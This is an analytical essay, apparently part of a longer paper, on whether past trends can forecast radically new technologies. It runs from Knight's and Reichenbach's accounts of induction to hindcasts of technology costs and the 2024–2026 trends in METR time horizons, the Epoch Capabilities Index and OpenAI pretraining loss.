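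Knight also limited the argument by conceding that nothing is absolutely unique. People can always form a class if they accept loose enough similarities, and he thought there was probably never a case with no basis of comparison at all. The difference between an insurable risk and a pure estimate is therefore one of degree. People can also group decisions by who makes them. If a manager has made many decisions of different kinds, colleagues can use the manager's past successes to decide how far to trust the next decision. Knight considered this ability to assess other people's judgment essential to business. Companies thus normally cope with the uncertainty he described, though it may affect radically new technologies more than most.

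### Vinge on discarding old models

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) made a stronger claim about superhuman intelligence. He predicted that people would create it within thirty years and called this event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". He compared it to the appearance of human beings. Other animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that did this faster still would speed up progress again, including the creation of even more intelligent machines.

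Vinge quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all such activities could design better machines than people can. This is a serious argument because it identifies a cause of the old trend. If past progress depended on the speed of human researchers, even a long record of it gives no direct evidence about how fast machines would do research.

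Yet Vinge relied on a trend to predict when the Singularity would come. Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and largely on that basis he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The trend alone was not enough to set a date, because people disagreed about how powerful the hardware would have to be. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case Vinge thought the hardware might be up to ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing the smaller gap would take 15 years and the larger one 50.

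Vinge also wrote that if the sceptics were right, engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and the performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The old trend would eventually end in either case.

Recent AI forecasts also depart from the trend. Lifland and colleagues predict faster progress and *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts slower progress, but neither treats the past as useless. Both use other evidence, about research or computing budgets, to correct the trend line.

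### Three claims of novelty

People who call a technology radically new may mean that nothing in the past resembles it closely enough to be a guide, that a past regularity will stop, or that the technology follows no regularity at all. Knight's argument supports the first claim, and Vinge's mainly supports the second. None of the three claims contradicts Reichenbach's four premises, but each affects his argument differently.

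| Claim | Effect on Reichenbach's argument | Effect on a forecast made today |
|---|---|---|
| There is no regularity of any kind | It stands, but every method fails | No forecast has any support |
| An old regularity will stop | It stands, and the rule will still find the limit if there is one | The old trend is misleading |
| There is no class of similar cases | It cannot be applied until there is a series | The rule gives no estimate |

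If there is no regularity of any kind, then no frequency connected with the technology has a limit. Reichenbach's fourth premise covers this case, since no method can find a limit that does not exist. Experts and theories can't help either, because they too rely on regularities. Reichenbach advised people to give up prediction only if they knew they were in this situation, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that about a technology that barely exists. Knight thought that for practical purposes we can ignore the possibility that nature is inconsistent. Vinge also assumed some regularity, since he expected economic and military competition to keep driving progress towards the Singularity.

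If an old regularity will stop, Reichenbach's guarantee survives, because a limit depends only on how a series continues. Changing the first k results changes the proportion after n events by at most k/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The present forecast may still be worthless. Suppose a quantity has grown by a doublings a year for k years, and from then on grows by b doublings a year. After t more years, average growth is (ka + tb)/(k + t). A forecaster who uses this average to estimate the new rate will be wrong by

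k × |a − b| / (k + t) doublings a year.

The error falls to a chosen margin e when t reaches k × (|a − b|/e − 1). If growth jumps from two doublings a year to four, and the forecaster wants to be within half a doubling, the rule needs 21 years to recover if the earlier record covers seven years, and 42 if it covers 14. A longer record usually makes a forecast more trustworthy, but it also slows the rule's recovery after a break.

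If nothing resembles the technology, Reichenbach's rule has no observed proportion to project. Anyone can apply the rule once the technology has produced a series of results, but that doesn't help with a decision that has to be made earlier, or with an event that can happen only once.

Reichenbach denied that people are ever without a usable past in principle. He accepted that nobody could calculate the probability of a war in the coming year, but he blamed this on a lack of statistics relating wars to social conditions. He meant his advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics for such problems. For a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, this means using the death rate among forty-year-olds with the disease, not the rate for all men of forty.

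Reichenbach also showed how using a narrower reference class improves predictions. Suppose the cases divide into two equal subgroups, and an event happens in a quarter of the cases in one and three quarters of the cases in the other. Someone who makes the same prediction for every case will be right half the time, but someone who can tell the subgroups apart will be right three quarters of the time by predicting the more common outcome in each. With a new technology, the narrow class may contain no past cases, so the forecaster has to use a broader one and should expect to be wrong more often.

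### Carbon and concatenated inductions

Reichenbach's fuller answer was that science consists of concatenated inductions, which are linked so that one can correct another. It does not apply his rule to one series in isolation. A simple example is the inference that carbon will melt because other substances do. The table below, simplified from Reichenbach's, arranges the observations by rising temperature.

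| Substance | Low temperature | Higher | Higher still | Highest reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Solid | Liquid | Liquid | Liquid |
| Iron | Solid | Solid | Liquid | Liquid |
| Carbon | Solid | Solid | Solid | Solid |

If we read across each row, the straight rule implies that copper and iron are always liquid above a certain temperature, and that carbon never melts. Comparing the rows is an induction about whole series, and it overrides the conclusion from carbon's own row.

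In Reichenbach's terms, each row gives a blind posit, and comparing the rows gives each posit a weight. The posit that carbon never melts has a low weight because it conflicts with almost all the others, so chemists replace it. But the comparison is itself a blind posit, since nobody has proved that other substances are a guide to carbon.

Reichenbach considered the objection that chemists had a better reason than counting rows. They knew from atomic theory that heat makes atoms move faster and so breaks up the structure of solids. He agreed that such theories matter, but held that they rest on inductions too. When Newton found a single law that covered both Galileo's falling bodies and Kepler's planets, each man's observations began to support the other's conclusions. A theory can thus connect fields that look quite different, which is what a forecaster needs when a technology has no close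 precedent.

### Technologies that were once new

A technology with no past of its own still belongs to the class of technologies that were once new. We can make a table with a row for each technology and a column for each year since its introduction. The new technology's row will be short or empty, but the other rows still give us evidence about it. Suppose that 30 of 40 earlier technologies kept up their early rate of growth for another three years. If we know nothing else that distinguishes the new technology, the posit that it will do the same has a weight of 0.75. These figures are invented, but studies of how long trends have lasted could supply real ones.

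This comparison is weaker than the one for carbon. Almost all substances melt, so it hardly matters which ones chemists include. Technologies have had more varied histories, so the choice of class can change the answer. If ten of the 40 technologies also seemed unprecedented when they were new, and only four of those kept up their growth, the weight falls to 0.4 and is based on ten cases instead of 40.

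Reichenbach met the same difficulty when he asked how probable it is that a new physical theory is true. We could compare it with all scientific theories, with physical theories, or only with modern ones. He again recommended the narrowest class large enough for reliable statistics, but admitted that we could easily find a subclass of any such class with a considerably different success rate. Until better statistics existed, people would have to rely on crude appraisals.

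A follower of Vinge could also object that none of the 40 technologies designed its own successors. If this difference matters, adding more technologies like them will not help. The closest precedent Vinge could find was the rise of humankind, which is a class with one member. The straight rule gives an estimate of 1 from a single favourable case, but Reichenbach's argument gives no reason to think that estimate is close to the truth.

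The objector still has to show that the difference is relevant. Every technology has some feature that earlier ones lacked, just as every patient has some feature that no other patient shares. Good tries to show relevance by explaining how machines that design machines would change the pace of progress. Calling a technology unprecedented does not explain why its growth should differ from that of earlier technologies.

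### The charge of selective doubt

People who reject trend forecasts because a technology is new may still expect little to change. That expectation is also a forecast. It extends the present into the future, and so assumes uniformity just as a trend forecast does. If AI is too new for its past rate of progress to be informative, then its past effects on jobs or security are uninformative too, however small they have been.

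Forecasts based on a mechanism also need support. Vinge argued that governments could not prevent the Singularity, because a country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also argued that strict safety rules would make a machine less capable, so competitors would build less restricted ones. Both arguments rely on generalisations about how rivals behave. Reichenbach thought that a great scientist differs from a clairvoyant because known facts support the scientist's forecast. By that standard, Vinge's forecast is only a guess unless known facts support it, and if they do, part of the past is still a guide.

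Reichenbach thought poorly of sceptics who put their principles aside when they drive. They turn the wheel to the right when they want to go right, although they claim to have no reason to expect the car to follow. Someone who says that no past regularity applies to a new technology, but plans for it as if some did, is open to the same criticism.

Predictions of radical change also have a track record. Vinge mentioned the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. Reichenbach accepted this kind of evidence. He noted that people hesitate to trust an astronomer's new theory of how the universe evolved because earlier theories of that kind have fared badly.

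Such a record is less informative when the predicted event can happen only once. Someone who predicts every year that it will not happen that year is right until it does. After thirty years without the event, they have made thirty correct predictions, whether the event is one year away or will never happen. Counting correct predictions therefore favours them over anyone who predicted the event too early, until the year it happens.

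The charge of selective doubt succeeds against someone who denies all regularity and still makes forecasts, and against someone who says that a technology belongs to no class and concludes that life will go on as before. A person could avoid the charge by declining to forecast anything, but would then have no basis for choosing between preparing for change and doing nothing. Briesen argues, about suspending judgment in general, that people often have to make predictions anyway.

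### Doubting one series and trusting others

The charge fails against people who doubt a particular trend because they trust a better established regularity. Suppose water in an open kettle starts at 20°C and warms by 8 degrees a minute. Extending the trend gives 100°C after ten minutes and 180°C after twenty. Someone who knows from experience that water in an open kettle stops getting hotter once it boils will accept the first forecast and reject the second. A forecaster can consistently use a trend to work out when that trend will end.

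Vinge's argument has this form. He used the hardware trend to estimate when machines would overtake people, and argued that progress would then follow different rules. But his evidence for the break was much weaker than our evidence about kettles, which people have watched boil countless times. In 1993 nobody had seen a machine surpass human intelligence and speed up its own development. Vinge had a theoretical argument and one analogy for the break, and he admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow the Singularity.

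Hume explained how a well-established regularity can support a conclusion about something new. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a single careful experiment can be enough to identify a cause. In such cases people rely on a broader principle, supported by "millions" of experiments, that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects. For example, a chemist who makes a new compound and measures its melting point once will expect other pure samples to melt at the same temperature, because the chemist knows that other pure compounds behave consistently.

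Similarly, someone who has tested a new AI model can expect an exact copy to perform about as well on the same tasks. The principle helps less in predicting later models, because people who claim radical novelty deny that those models will resemble the present one in the relevant respects.

On another view of induction, selective doubt is normal. Norton (2025) holds in *The Material Theory of Induction* that background facts must warrant each inductive inference, and that an empiricist will look to experience to support those facts. *What Powers Inductive Inference?* defends this theory partly by arguing that every attempt to find a universal formal rule of induction has failed. On this theory, the chemist's inference depends on facts about pure compounds, and a forecast of AI progress depends on facts about what drives that progress, so someone can doubt that those drivers will persist without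 doubting anything about chemistry. Reichenbach, by contrast, traced all scientific inferences back to one form of induction, but his carbon example also allows people to reject one induction on the basis of others.

Under this reply, people who expect a trend to break must name the regularity they trust more and show that it has better support. Evidence can also help them estimate the size of the break. Suppose each doubling of a technology takes a year, with half the time spent on research and half on building equipment. If machines start to do the research ten times as fast, while construction takes as long as before, a doubling will take about 29 weeks. If research had taken up the whole year, a doubling would take about five weeks. Forecasters can estimate construction time from ordinary factories and power stations, so even those who think automated research has no precedent have evidence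 for choosing between these figures.

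## How well trends predicted earlier technologies

Researchers have tested how well trend forecasts would have worked for earlier technologies by choosing a past date, extending the trend using only data from before that date, and comparing the forecast with what happened next. This procedure, called hindcasting, is a form of method-level induction. It lets researchers score a forecasting rule on thousands of cases without waiting for the future.

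### Three tests on past costs

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules for predicting cost, using cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. Under Moore's law, in the general form the paper used, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles. Goddard's law relates cost to the current year's production. The other three rules were a delayed version of Wright's law and two combinations of rules.

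Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. One combination fitted the past well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. All six rules treat cost in multiples, so the test doesn't compare a forecaster who averages doublings with one who averages yearly amounts.

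Errors also grew the further ahead people forecast. Nagy and colleagues used solar electricity costs up to 2009 to forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents based on the expected error. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a rule very close to the translated version of Reichenbach's. They applied it to the logarithm of cost and started each forecast from the latest cost. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. They based each forecast on only six years of data, or five yearly changes, to get as many forecasts as possible, but this also puts the forecaster in the position of someone studying a young technology. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

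Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, then compared Moore's and Wright's laws on 51 of the same technologies. They assumed that future production was known, which favored Wright's law, yet the two sets of forecast errors were nearly the same because production usually grew exponentially too. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls at the same rate every year, about 7%, as Moore's law describes. The two laws would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up or slowed down, but these records contain few such cases.

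### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how large the errors should be. Suppose the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock with variance K². The forecaster estimates μ from the average of m past changes and uses this estimate to forecast t years ahead. The error then has two parts:

error = t × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next t shocks.

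An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying the drift by t multiplies its variance by t², so the first part has a variance of K² × t²/m. The second part has a variance of K² × t, because it adds up t independent shocks. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the variances add up:

error variance = K² × (t + t²/m).

A forecast five years ahead based on five past yearly changes has a standard error of about 3.2K, where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. With twenty past changes, the standard error is 2.5K. Even an endless record would leave 2.2K, because nobody can know the future shocks. A short record is only a moderate handicap at five years. It matters more at 20 years, where the standard error is 10K with five past changes and 6.3K with twenty.

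Future shocks and uncertainty about the slope of the trend contribute equally to the forecast error when t = m, meaning the forecast extends as many years ahead as the record covers. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the slope contributes more. Reichenbach warned against extending a curve by any considerable length but did not say what length counts as considerable. The number of years in the record is a reasonable benchmark.

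The hindcasts test the formula's assumption that the drift never changes, since real trends could break at any time. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, even after a correction for estimating K from so few data. Farmer and Lafond could account for the excess by assuming that each year's shock partly carries over into the next, so that good and bad years cluster. Otherwise, the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as predicted, though progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons.

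They also varied the length of the record, and errors shrank as it grew from 4 yearly changes to 16. If trends had changed often, short records would have worked better, because old data would have been misleading. The result is some evidence for using the plain average rather than rules that give recent years extra weight, though the comparison could include only technologies with long records.

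Calculating a hit rate from these results requires choosing a margin, so we count a forecast as a hit if it is between half and double the actual cost. For the table, we applied Farmer and Lafond's formula, including the clustering of shocks, to four of their technologies, assuming the forecaster has data on five yearly changes in cost.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | K | Hits 1 year ahead | Hits 5 years ahead | Hits 10 years ahead |
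|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white television | 7% | 0.08 | over 99% | 97% | 78% |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | over 99% | 75% | 48% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | 91% | 35% | 20% |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 56% | 16% | 9% |

Technologies that improved faster were generally more erratic, so their trends predicted the exact cost less accurately, though they could still predict well whether it would rise or fall. If memory had been getting cheaper at its average rate for the past five years, the same formula gives a 93% chance that it would be cheaper still five years later. For solar modules the chance is only 80%, because a few bad years could more easily cancel their slower progress.

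### Trends against experts

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested experts' forecasts and forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The forecasts from the two laws had medians closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often than the experts' ranges did. Both kinds of forecast underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The researchers think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces.

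This is a fairly small test. One of the researchers, quoted in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, pointed out that it covers one period and a group of related technologies. If governments subsidise solar and wind power in the same decade, six forecasts can all be too pessimistic for the same reason. Still, Farmer and Lafond mention that experts have also been too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three.

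Elaborate models have not done better than experts. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that the large models used in climate policy substantially overestimated future renewable energy costs. Forecasts based on past costs did quite well, and actual costs typically fell within their 95% ranges. The large models' projections are now much closer to the trend.

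Experts may be more useful if they are asked to classify a technology. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a team led by Sievert asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much customisation it needed, then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies of that type. When the team checked the method on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Forecasters can use this method when a technology is too new to have a trend, but only if there are older technologies of the same type.

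### Jumps and changes of slope

Trends could predict well on average and still miss occasional large jumps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched history for such jumps and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends, of which 20 contained at least one substantial jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten most extreme events, each of which clearly contributed more progress than another century of the old trend would have.

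AI Impacts (2015) mostly chose trends that looked likely to contain a jump, so these figures do not show that half of all trends contain one. It describes its count as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. Even so, 18 of the 38 trends had no substantial jump. The count also leaves out how long each trend ran, which a forecaster would need to estimate the chance of a jump in the next five years.

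A jump also differs from a trend break, which is a lasting change of slope. If a technology leaps ahead and then resumes its old rate of progress, forecasts made before the leap will be wrong, but those made afterwards can use the old slope. After a trend break, forecasts that use the old slope will continue to be wrong. *From Sputnik to Starship* found evidence of a trend break in the cost of launching cargo into space, which has fallen faster with experience since about 2010.

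Forecasters can sometimes predict a change of slope by dividing a cost into parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer did this for electricity from wind. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly each year. They forecast about 43 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050 and an eventual floor of about 35. For solar power, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year, so they expect the total to keep falling, reaching about 8 dollars in 2050. Their wind forecast departs from the trend in total cost because they trust the trends in the parts more.

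### The technologies that left no record

Nagy and colleagues included a technology in their database only if it had at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data in a constant unit, which excluded any product that failed sooner. Lafond and colleagues took their cases from earlier publications on falling costs and warned of a "strong sample bias". Farmer and Lafond found that their results held when they removed a random half of the technologies, but this does not show whether the results would hold for technologies that were never in the dataset.

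Dropping the 13 technologies without significant improvement is a smaller problem than it may seem. One of them, crude oil, had no clear price trend, and the rule can forecast a flat price as easily as a falling one. The exclusion matters more for technologies that improved at first and then stopped or got worse, because their early trends would have given wrong forecasts. Farmer and Lafond selected technologies using each one's whole record, which a forecaster in a technology's sixth year would not have had.

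Suppose a fifth of young technologies stall or disappear before they leave a usable record, and the trend forecast fails for all of them. A 75% hit rate among the rest would then mean a 60% hit rate overall. None of these tests measures what share of technologies actually stalls or disappears this early.

Many of the technologies were also old. Milk, beer and aluminium had been produced long before their records began, and much of the data concerns industrial chemicals. The costs of such products changed slowly and smoothly, with values of K mostly below 0.1. Transistors, computer memory, laser diodes and DNA sequencing are closer to what people mean by a radically new technology, and their values of K ranged from 0.24 to 0.83. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that forecasts for a new technology will be as accurate as the average for the whole dataset.

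For a young technology as erratic as solar modules or computer memory, forecasts based on cost trends would fall within a wide margin of the actual cost more than 90% of the time at one year and between about 35% and 75% of the time at five years. Both rates should be reduced by an unknown amount to account for technologies that disappeared.

### From costs to capabilities

Farmer and Lafond studied costs because they had the data and could compare costs across technologies. Some cost trends are also capability trends. If the cost of computer memory halves, a buyer can get twice as much for the same money. Other capabilities don't add up this way. For example, two components that each withstand 100 volts can't always be combined to withstand 200 safely. For such capabilities, a fall in cost is only indirect evidence of what the best product will be able to do.

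The direct evidence is more limited. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. The actual numbers for 2014 to 2018 all fell within the forecast range. The test was easy because they had 44 years of data and forecast only four years ahead.

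M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used catalogue records of about 1.74 million electronic components to track the best available products. In a sample of 29 capabilities, they found 63 periods in which the best level rose by more than about 26% a year, and 49 of these lasted a single year. A smooth trend can describe such a series well over a decade and still be wrong every year, as it can when growth alternates between fast and slow years.

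They then tried to predict these advances in 204 capabilities for each year from 2005 to 2023, using only earlier data. An advance occurred in about 11% of cases. The model based on each capability's own history had an average squared error of 0.0980 (a perfect score is zero). Giving every case the same 11% chance would have scored 0.0975, though nobody could have known the 11% rate in advance. Adding 20 indicators, including competition between manufacturers, made the forecasts worse. The capabilities' histories therefore gave almost no help in predicting when the next large advance would come, even where progress over many years was substantial.

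## How well trends have predicted AI

Forecasters of AI rely mainly on three short series. METR's time horizons go back to 2019. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one score, and a record of how well OpenAI's models predict text both start in 2022. Forecasts from these series have run into three problems. When the trend changes, the forecast is wrong. When models become too capable for the test to measure, nobody can tell how wrong the forecast was. When two series show different trends, the forecaster has to choose which one to extend.

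### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then gives a model six attempts at every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts that chance at 50%.

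A model with a two-hour horizon may have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score the answers.

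METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit an S-curve with a ceiling because it has seen no slowdown, and without a slowdown, a small change in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

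### A trend that changed

According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a revision in January 2026 confirmed METR's suspicion that horizons had begun to double faster than every seven months. Among models released since the start of 2024, horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months, so they grew by a factor of about ten a year rather than 3.3.

A forecast that kept to the seven-month rate after the change would have been half the true value after seven months and too low by a factor of 3.3 after a year. If a hit is a forecast between half and double the true value, as it was for the cost forecasts, the old trend would have produced hits for seven months and misses after that.

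The size of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in METR's horizons became 40% faster in October 2024. That would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five, so horizons would grow by a factor of about 5 in a year instead of 10.

Part of the speed-up could also come from the uneven scale that Fithian described, on which tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. If models' ability grew steadily, their time horizons would rise quickly through that range, and progress would seem to accelerate. But on longer tasks, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so the uneven scale cannot explain why growth stayed fast once horizons had reached several hours.

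### A test that ran out

Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 already allowed for some acceleration. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after it. METR estimated the new model's horizon at 12 hours, whereas a doubling time of seven months would have given 6.4 hours and a doubling time of 3.5 months would have given 8.2.

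That estimate does not clearly refute either trend, because its 95% interval, which Cotra gave on the blog Planned Obsolescence as 5.3 to 66 hours, includes both forecasts. From a starting point of five hours, the central estimate implies that horizons were doubling every two months. The low end implies a doubling time of two and a half years, and the high end about 20 days.

The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks left that could challenge the model. Only 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. METR had also guessed the human times for many of the long tasks instead of measuring them. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result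 for that model as "at least" 16 hours.

Cotra had other reasons for thinking the January forecast too low. Agents had written a web browser and a compiler, tasks with very precise specifications that would have taken a person weeks or months. With ten months of the year left, she found it implausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would by then exceed 100 hours. If so, the January median was too low by a factor of more than four, and the top of the range, 40 hours, by a factor of more than 2.5. The forecast was probably too low, but nobody can say by how much, because METR cannot measure a horizon of 100 hours with its current tasks, and a reading of "at least 16" hours is compatible with nearly all of the original range of 15 to 40.

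Adding longer tasks might not solve the problem. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could divide them up. Cotra suspects that teams can also break many large software projects into pieces of a few weeks each. A model that could reliably do 80 hours of work might then make progress on projects of almost any size, so its time horizon would rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a task would take a large team, which would better reflect the part of the work that nobody can divide.

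A test that runs out of hard enough tasks conceals slowdowns as well as accelerations. A comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that the fast growth might be a one-time gain from companies scaling up reinforcement learning until it used about as much computing power as the earlier stage of training. On that view, the gain would move the old trend forward by less than a year and then end. *METR time horizons now 10x year* likewise expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. By spring 2026 the best models were at the limit of what METR could measure, so its chart could no longer clearly test either prediction.

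The doubling time is still more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis barely changed the doubling times, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the estimate is 24 hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours, a wider range than Cotra gave. Forecasting a particular horizon requires an accurate estimate of the level as well as the rate.

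### An index with one clear break

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not depend on one set of tasks, so it is less likely to run out. Combining tests requires a way to compare models that answered different questions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the method for a similar index of mathematical ability. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the model's chance of answering correctly is

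1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a = 1, a model answers half the questions at its own level and 73% of those one unit easier. The researchers choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers, then stretch the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Harder questions can extend such a scale upwards, but its units come from the model, so a straight line on it has no deeper significance than a straight line on any other scale.

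In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then, the best score on the Epoch index has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without this ability at 6 points a year. Someone who extended the slower trend for two years from September 2024 would have predicted a gain of 12 points, while the faster rate gives 28. The faster trend has been roughly straight, so a forecaster who noticed the change early and adopted the new slope would have done well.

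Epoch AI also tested how well different curves would have predicted the data. For each of four measures, the researchers fitted eight curves to the early results and used them to predict the later ones, then added one more result to the fitting data and repeated. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The main score was the average error over the six months after the fitted results.

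On three of the measures (the Epoch index, METR's horizons and the maths index), a single straight line fit worse than curves that allowed for faster growth. Two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the test did not show how fast progress would be from then on.

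The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning puzzles in WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

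This is the closest thing in AI to the hindcasts of technology costs, but it favors the winning forecast more than a real test would have. In the summer of 2024, nobody outside the companies could have fitted a line to reasoning models, because none had been released. The researchers knew where to divide the data because they already knew what had happened. The result supports extending the new slope once a break is under way, but it gives no reason to think anyone could have predicted the break itself by extrapolation.

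### Seven times faster

The third series concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

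In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model assigned to the right token grew by 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

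By the standard of the cost studies, this trend should have been easy to extend, since there were more than three years of data and the forecast reached only nine months ahead. The old line implied a fall of about 0.017 between February and November 2026, but the fitted fall was about 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace. Someone who had concluded from the nearly flat record that pretraining was exhausted would have been just as wrong. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads the data as evidence against that view.

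The sharpness of the break depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times as fast. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from the same period, did about as well as the later GPT-5.5. A plot of the best loss to date would therefore show an earlier drop and a gentler change in 2026.

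The measurements may also be imperfect. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

Anthropic's data provide a partial check. In December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responding to OpenAI's proposal that companies use such measurements to limit development. Techkoll reports that METR judged Anthropic's loss to have fallen faster in 2026 too, though the change was less clear than in OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. Each company tests its models on its own data, so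 people can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

### Series that disagreed

If loss measures something close to intelligence, a sevenfold acceleration should also appear in other measures. But neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, has a matching break in early 2026. In 2024, by contrast, both the Epoch index and METR's horizons sped up while OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

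Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't affect the original model's loss. Kaplan concludes that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable.

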